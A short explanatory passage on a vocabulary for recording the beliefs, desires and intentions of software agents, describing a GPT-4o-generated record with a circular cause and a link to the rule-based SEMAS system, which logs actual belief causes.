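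In another case, GPT-4o used the vocabulary to describe an agent's response to a request for $250 from someone called Ghadeh. The record leads from the notification to a belief, a desire to pay and an intention to pay. It also lists the intention as a trigger of the process that produced it, so the intention is recorded as one of its own causes. GPT-4o wrote the record from a description of the events, and nothing in the experiment forced the record to match what any agent had done.

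Zuppiroli and colleagues also connected the vocabulary to SEMAS, a rule-based BDI system. A preliminary version worked with about 100,000 statements about Italian researchers and their co-authors. SEMAS turns such statements into beliefs, applies its rules and writes the results back in the same format. A rule fires only if the required beliefs are present, so the program can log the actual cause of a new belief when adding it. If a language model supplied one of those beliefs, the log could include the model's name and input text.
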